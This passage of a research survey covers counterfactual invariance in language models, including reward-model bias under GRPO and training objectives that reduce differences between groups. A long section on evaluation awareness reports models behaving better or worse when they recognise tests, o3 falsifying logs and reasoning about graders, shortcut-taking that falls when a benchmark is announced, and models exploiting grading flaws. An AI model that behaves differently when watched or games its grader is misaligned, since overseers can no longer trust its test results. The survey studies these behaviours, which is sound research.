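Comparing counts raises a false alarm when the model splits a feature, and it fails to detect the change in weights. The similarity score is nearly the same for the harmless split as for the omission that reversed the verdict, and both scores are far above a floor of about 0.6. Only comparing verdicts identifies the two serious changes, but it would miss a case in which the model reached the same verdict for worse reasons.

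A score above the floor shows that the two lists concern the same case, but not that they contain the same features. A stricter standard would be the similarity between two lists that the model produces for the same clean case. Kilov and colleagues checked that their measure can detect failure by testing a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, whose scores fell to the floor or below under several kinds of noise. The measure therefore doesn't give everything a high score, but it may still miss the omission of one important feature, because a very weak model may fail in cruder ways. The researchers accept that the changes in number could reflect moral changes that the embedding is too coarse to detect.

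The changes in number are also hard to interpret. With 1,000 cases, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant, and the study reports significance without the size or direction of the differences.

These studies therefore contradict one another less than their conclusions suggest. The 2025 experiments rated the quality of answers from older models. Sauter and Schirmer measured verdicts after changes that arguably should matter, and MORPH-1K measured the wording of features after changes that shouldn't. A direct test of the disagreement would add irrelevant detail to a case and check for changes in both the verdict and the features that the model gives as decisive.

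### Open-ended answers

Most people ask language models for advice, explanations or drafts. These answers contain no single verdict to compare, and exact matching does not work on them. Suppose a model writes a 200-word answer, and each word independently has a 99% chance of being the same when the model answers the identical prompt again. The two answers would match completely only 13% of the time, so exact matching would give a flip rate of 87% even though no nuisance had changed.

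Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, propose comparing what an answer does for the reader. They write $H(Y)$ for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of an answer $Y$. For two prompts $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the nuisance, output invariance becomes

$$p\big(H(Y) = h \mid x\big) \approx p\big(H(Y) = h \mid x'\big) \quad \text{for every } h$$

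This allows different wording and random variation, as long as the same kinds of answer are equally likely under both prompts. It also catches differences that a word count might miss, such as an answer written as if the reader were less capable.

No program can compute $H$ for arbitrary text. Demir and colleagues used three language models as judges to score each answer on whether its substance, tone and assumptions about ability would be the same for another group, and on whether it commented needlessly on the person's race or gender. The judges received one answer at a time, without the other version of the prompt, so they could miss a difference that appears only when the two answers are side by side. They gave identical scores 81% of the time on prompts where group membership should not matter. But most scores were near the top of the scale, and agreement beyond chance was only fair,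 at 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over many answers are more reliable than any single score.

### Selective invariance

A language model shouldn't ignore race and gender altogether. Someone who asks for notable female filmmakers wants a different list from someone who asks for male ones, and sex can change the right answer to a question about health risks. The same detail is a core feature in these requests but a nuisance in a request for cooking instructions. A lender can use a list of excluded features because its model has one task, but such a list would make a general assistant worse.

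Demir and colleagues therefore set the requirement for each request rather than for each feature. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male, and sorted the pairs into three classes.

| Class | Pairs | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | Give equivalent answers |
| Dependent | 379 | Notable filmmakers of one gender | Use the detail |
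| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either is acceptable |

One language model wrote the pairs, and another checked and classified them under a policy that the researchers had developed with experts. The researchers acknowledge that the classes reflect contestable judgements. One pair consists of questions about how a black or a white person can reach a long-term savings goal. For the black person, a trained model recommended black-led financial institutions and community programmes, and the judges marked the pair down. Some users might welcome those suggestions, but the answer also contained dubious statistics about black savers, which are easier to object to.

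### Why reinforcement learning can widen the differences

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns to produce more of those that score well. The scores come from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Demir and colleagues tested whether this kind of training affects output invariance. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,000 conversations without any reference to people, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the pairs in the invariant class.

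The model's answers became more helpful according to the reward model, but the differences between groups grew. The judges' scores for the model's answers fell on all four criteria. The gap between groups also widened on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people.

The reward model helps explain this. The researchers took answers with no racial or gendered words and scored each under both versions of the prompt. The same answer scored higher under the white prompt than the black one 69% of the time, and higher under the male prompt than the female one 74% of the time.

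| | Answer written for the white or male prompt | Answer written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward under the white prompt | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Extra reward under the male prompt | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Each row combines two effects. The average of its two numbers, about 0.24 for race and 0.23 for gender, measures a general preference for the white or male prompt. Half the difference between them, 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, measures the bonus an answer gets under the prompt the model wrote it for.

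The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the general preference but not the bonus. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, here 16, and converts their rewards $r_i$ to

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for that prompt. If the reward model adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, the mean rises by that amount and $z_i$ doesn't change.

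Now suppose that under the female prompt a plain answer gets a reward of 5.0 and one with special remarks for women gets 5.4. Under the male prompt, a plain answer gets 5.2 and one with special remarks for men gets 5.6. Normalisation removes the 0.2 that the male prompt adds, but within each prompt's group the tailored answer still scores above the plain one. The model therefore learns to tailor its answers to each gender, and its answers to the two prompts become more different. GRPO cannot correct this because it never compares answers across the two prompts.

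### Four training objectives

Demir and colleagues tried four ways of adding the missing comparison. Response Matching penalises any difference between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This is too strict, because it also penalises a harmless "she" in place of "he".

The other objectives compare rewards instead of words. Reward Symmetrization uses a program, $\tau$, that swaps words such as "she" and "he" or "black" and "white" in an answer. The method scores the original answer under its own prompt and the swapped answer under the other prompt, then trains on the average. This lowers the reward for an answer that does well only under its own prompt. But an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still averages 6, which is higher than the average for an answer with 5 and 5, so large differences between the two rewards can remain.

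Reward Expectation Matching penalises the squared difference between the average rewards of the answers to the two prompts. This comparison is unreliable because reward models have no common scale across prompts. In the example above, a model that gave plain answers to everyone would still have a gap of 0.2.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves this by making each comparison under a single prompt. If $y$ is an answer to $x$ and $y'$ an answer to $x'$, it minimises

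$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

The first bracket compares the average reward, under the female prompt, of the answers the model wrote for women with that of the answers it wrote for men, after the latter are rewritten to refer to women. The second bracket makes the same comparison with the genders swapped. Any amount the reward model adds to all answers under one prompt cancels out. If the model writes equivalent answers for both groups, both brackets are zero.

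However, equal averages do not guarantee output invariance, as the example from Fawkes and Evans showed. A model could also close a gap by giving the better-served group worse answers. The ordinary reward remains part of the training signal and discourages this.

### What the training achieved

All four objectives reached about the same reward as ordinary reinforcement learning on prompts that mention no group. The judges scored Transformed Reward Expectation Matching highest, and most of its remaining failures were needless comments or disclaimers, not differences in substance. The researchers chose its penalty strength partly because the judges scored that setting highest, which gives the method a slight advantage in the comparison.

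Response Matching shows why open-ended tests are necessary. It did well on forced-choice benchmarks but much less well in free text. One model trained this way gave a fairly standard job description when asked about the role of a male change-management executive. For a female executive, it described someone who champions gender inclusion and has strong empathy. The next-word probabilities under the two prompts were close on average, but a few inserted phrases were enough to make the answers diverge. Another benchmark, BBQ, did not distinguish the methods at all, and even the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning looked unbiased on it.

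The objectives slowed the growth of the differences, but none kept the model as invariant as it had been before reinforcement learning. This comparison is a little unfair, since the starting model was invariant but not very helpful.

To test selective invariance, the researchers then trained two models on invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mention no group, applying an invariance objective only to the invariant pairs. One model used Reward Symmetrization and the other used Transformed Reward Expectation Matching. Both scored better on invariant pairs than the model with ordinary training, and both continued to use race and gender where the request called for it. They also scored better on agnostic pairs, whether judged by the standard for invariant answers or the one for dependent answers. But the gap on DiscrimEval was as large as with ordinary training. The model trained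 with the transformed objective also did worse on multiple-choice questions where the right answer requires treating groups differently, which suggests that it had become invariant on some requests where it shouldn't be.

This evidence comes from one small model and one reward model, and covers two racial groups and two genders. The word-swapping program doesn't change names, dialect or other indirect signs of group membership, so the method doesn't directly train a model to ignore them.

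### Consistency training

Demir and colleagues describe a related approach, consistency training, in which a model learns to respond to a prompt that contains biasing material as it would to the same prompt without that material (the clean prompt). Training can target either the model's answer to the clean prompt or the internal activity that the clean prompt produces. In 2025, Irpan and colleagues applied consistency training to sycophancy, where a model tends to agree with the user's stated opinion, and to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training.

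This suits a question that follows an opinion, because deleting the opinion leaves a clean question. It is harder to apply to a prompt about a female or male patient if the request makes no sense without the patient's sex. It also relies on the model's clean answer being good, and, like Response Matching, it can penalise harmless differences in wording.

A penalty that only compares two groups with each other allows both answers to get worse together, as long as they remain alike. Something like this happened with Reward Symmetrization, which reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of needless commentary about race or gender. The researchers suspect that such commentary earned high rewards under both versions of the prompt. A fixed standard, such as an answer without the commentary, would have penalized these additions.

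## When the nuisance is a sign that the model is being tested

Developers test language models for safety by putting them in invented situations where they could misbehave, for example by ignoring a warning or falsifying a record. These situations often contain signs that they are artificial, such as data that look made up or an obstacle with no natural reason to be there. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise such signs. The signs are a nuisance feature, because developers want a model to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its written principles for its Claude models, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

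### A feature that every test case shares

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $r_1$ when signs of testing are present and $r_0$ when they are absent. If a share $s$ of the situations in ordinary use happen to contain similar signs, and the situations are otherwise alike, the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use is

$$s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0$$

If every test case contains the signs, the tests estimate only $r_1$. After 3,000 independent cases without misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on $r_1$ is about 0.1%. But if $s$ is 10%, the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use could still be anywhere from 0% to about 90%. Running 30,000 such cases without misbehaviour would lower the bound on $r_1$ to about 0.01%, but the rate in ordinary use could still be as high as about 90%. Testing an X-ray model only at a hospital that uses no marker has the same limitation.

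Anthropic had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation for withholding the full results of a set of extreme scenarios, including one in which the model could resort to blackmail. The set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, and in all three the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the test in variants where it didn't write this, so adding more variants would hardly have helped.

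A model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use, may write that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. Only a change in behaviour counts as dependence on the nuisance, because a model can recognise a test without acting on it, just as a network can contain information about a hospital without using it.

### Whether models can tell

In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC was 0.83 overall. It was 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 37 openly available models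 with 500 of the chat transcripts. Their best AUC was 0.714, below the human baseline of 0.819 that they cite from the original study.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, including some from tests that developers now use before releasing a model. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

These measurements have nuisance features of their own. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a transcript from ordinary use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. All six models in that experiment rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of prompts in which a benchmark's format no longer matched its purpose. The AUC of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which suggests that it had mostly been recognising the format.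 That makes it a poor detector of tests in general, but if a developer's safety tests all have that format, the model's behaviour could still depend on it.

Asking a model whether a transcript is a test also doesn't show that it would have noticed without being asked, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models recognise spontaneously, assuming the models answer honestly.

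### Whether models write that they are in a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for remarks about testing. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such remarks became more common in OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share of safety-test answers in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no safety tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply started to mention safety tests everywhere.

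Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report released with the model, describes such remarks as significantly more frequent than in earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model made so many of these remarks.

When a model doesn't mention being tested, its behavior is harder to interpret. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models questions from a benchmark of honesty, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. Yet a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity separated these questions from ordinary conversations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. The classifier's score for a question hardly predicted whether the model would mention testing,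 with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, a random direction in the internal activity predicted this at least as well.

Training can also remove the remarks without removing what caused them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test in which o3 could falsify a log. Between late capability training and the model's release, the share of answers with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers do not yet know whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or to leave its reasoning about grading and oversight out of its text.

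### Whether behaviour changes

A model can mention testing more often without behaving differently. In another of the o3 tests, reasoning about oversight increased throughout the ability training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to its starting level. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two further studies that also support this. One found that remarks about testing had little effect on behaviour. The other compared how often models complied with requests in the two contexts and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.

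Anthropic tries to measure whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity review transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice the model made. The judge found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The model may have behaved better or worse in the audits than it otherwise would. To find out, someone has to vary the signs of testing and compare what the model does.

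### Comparing tests with real use

The most direct comparison is between test cases and similar cases from ordinary use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared the two for six models at OpenAI. They used a test of whether agents respect warnings and looked for similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

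Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. A safety score therefore can't be treated as a best case, even though one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test.

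The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is better evidence than the correlation with the models' guesses, but a prompt that says the test is about respecting warnings also reminds the agent to respect them, so it changes the instructions as well as the signs of testing.

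The comparison with real use has a similar problem, because the researchers could only roughly match the cases. If the warnings in real use were clearer or easier to obey, the models would have done better there even without recognising the test. The test was still informative about which models were safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored higher on the test also tended to do better in real use, though six models are too few to establish a pattern.

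More realistic test cases would contain fewer signs of testing. OpenAI has models continue real conversations while a second model simulates the responses of software tools. But inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the setting is artificial. Newer models are better at spotting them, so a test that was realistic enough for one generation of models may need replacing for the next.

### Adding a line about testing

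Paired prompts present the same task with and without a sign that the model is being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as real or as hypothetical. The model refused outright in 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Ambiguous answers rose by most of that difference, and clear compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%.

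However, "hypothetical" doesn't mean "test". A person might also reasonably discuss an imaginary crime more freely than a planned one. The researchers came closer to isolating the signs of testing in a second experiment. They added different framings to 200 harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models.

| Framing of the harmful request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% |
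| Academic wording | 18.1% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |

The line about a grader made the models comply less, as one would expect if they behaved better when tested. But the line about a real situation reduced compliance slightly more, even though it suggests that the model is not being tested. Both lines may simply have made the request seem more serious. If the researchers had tried only the line about a grader, they could easily have concluded that the models were reacting to being tested.

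The result also depended on how the researchers classified the answers. When a language model judged them, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant effect, but only one did when the researchers searched for key words instead.

A newer model responded more strongly to one such line. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task in which the model could take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of "agent behaviour". The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

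The author calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and compared results on only one task. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, and in the OpenAI study the purpose of the test mattered more than the fact of being tested. The version without the line was still an artificial task, so the model may already have recognised it as a test. One more sign may then change nothing, so the small effect on Fable 5.1 doesn't show that it ignores such signs.

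### Changing the internal representation

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and change the model's internal activity while it answers. In this method, called steering, they find a direction in that activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, then push the activity one way or the other along it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a check of this method on a model trained to add a certain kind of annotation to its code in tests but not in ordinary use. Steering the model towards ordinary use reduced the annotations.

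Heidari and colleagues steered four open models towards the test side. The average score for how clearly an answer shows awareness of a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. At high strengths, some models produced empty or garbled answers. Steering this strong may affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing, as in the earlier experiment that pushed a feature far outside its natural range. Nayan and colleagues therefore compared their steering with pushes in random directions, which did not have the same effects.

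Anthropic applied the method to safety behaviour and found that suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's representation of being tested made the model modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar increase in that model's cooperation with misuse, though the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

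Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The first is that the model may be less safe in ordinary use than its test scores suggest. The second is that the model's representation of being tested may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case the representation would also be active when a real user makes a harmful request. If so, steering interferes with the model's use of a core feature as well as the nuisance, and the drop in safety would not occur in ordinary use. A developer could look for evidence of the second explanation by checking whether the representation is active when real users attempt misuse.

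### Changing what the model has learned about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare a model that does what its grader rewards to the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals. Both can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. To measure how far a model follows its grader, they trained two copies of it on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style $f$ while the developer prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. If $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ the developer's, the measure is

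$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses the style $f$ rather than its opposite. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the developer, and zero if the documents make no difference. Because both copies train on matching documents, side effects that the two sets have in common cancel out.

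The researchers checked the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model with similar training, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched its makers' impression that it had learned to exploit grading flaws less thoroughly.

In versions of o3 saved during its ability training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. The same happened when the documents concerned honesty instead of coding style. Whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty or completed tasks made little difference to the model's honesty early in the training, but a large difference late in the training. These versions had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strongly the released o3 depends on what it has learned about graders.
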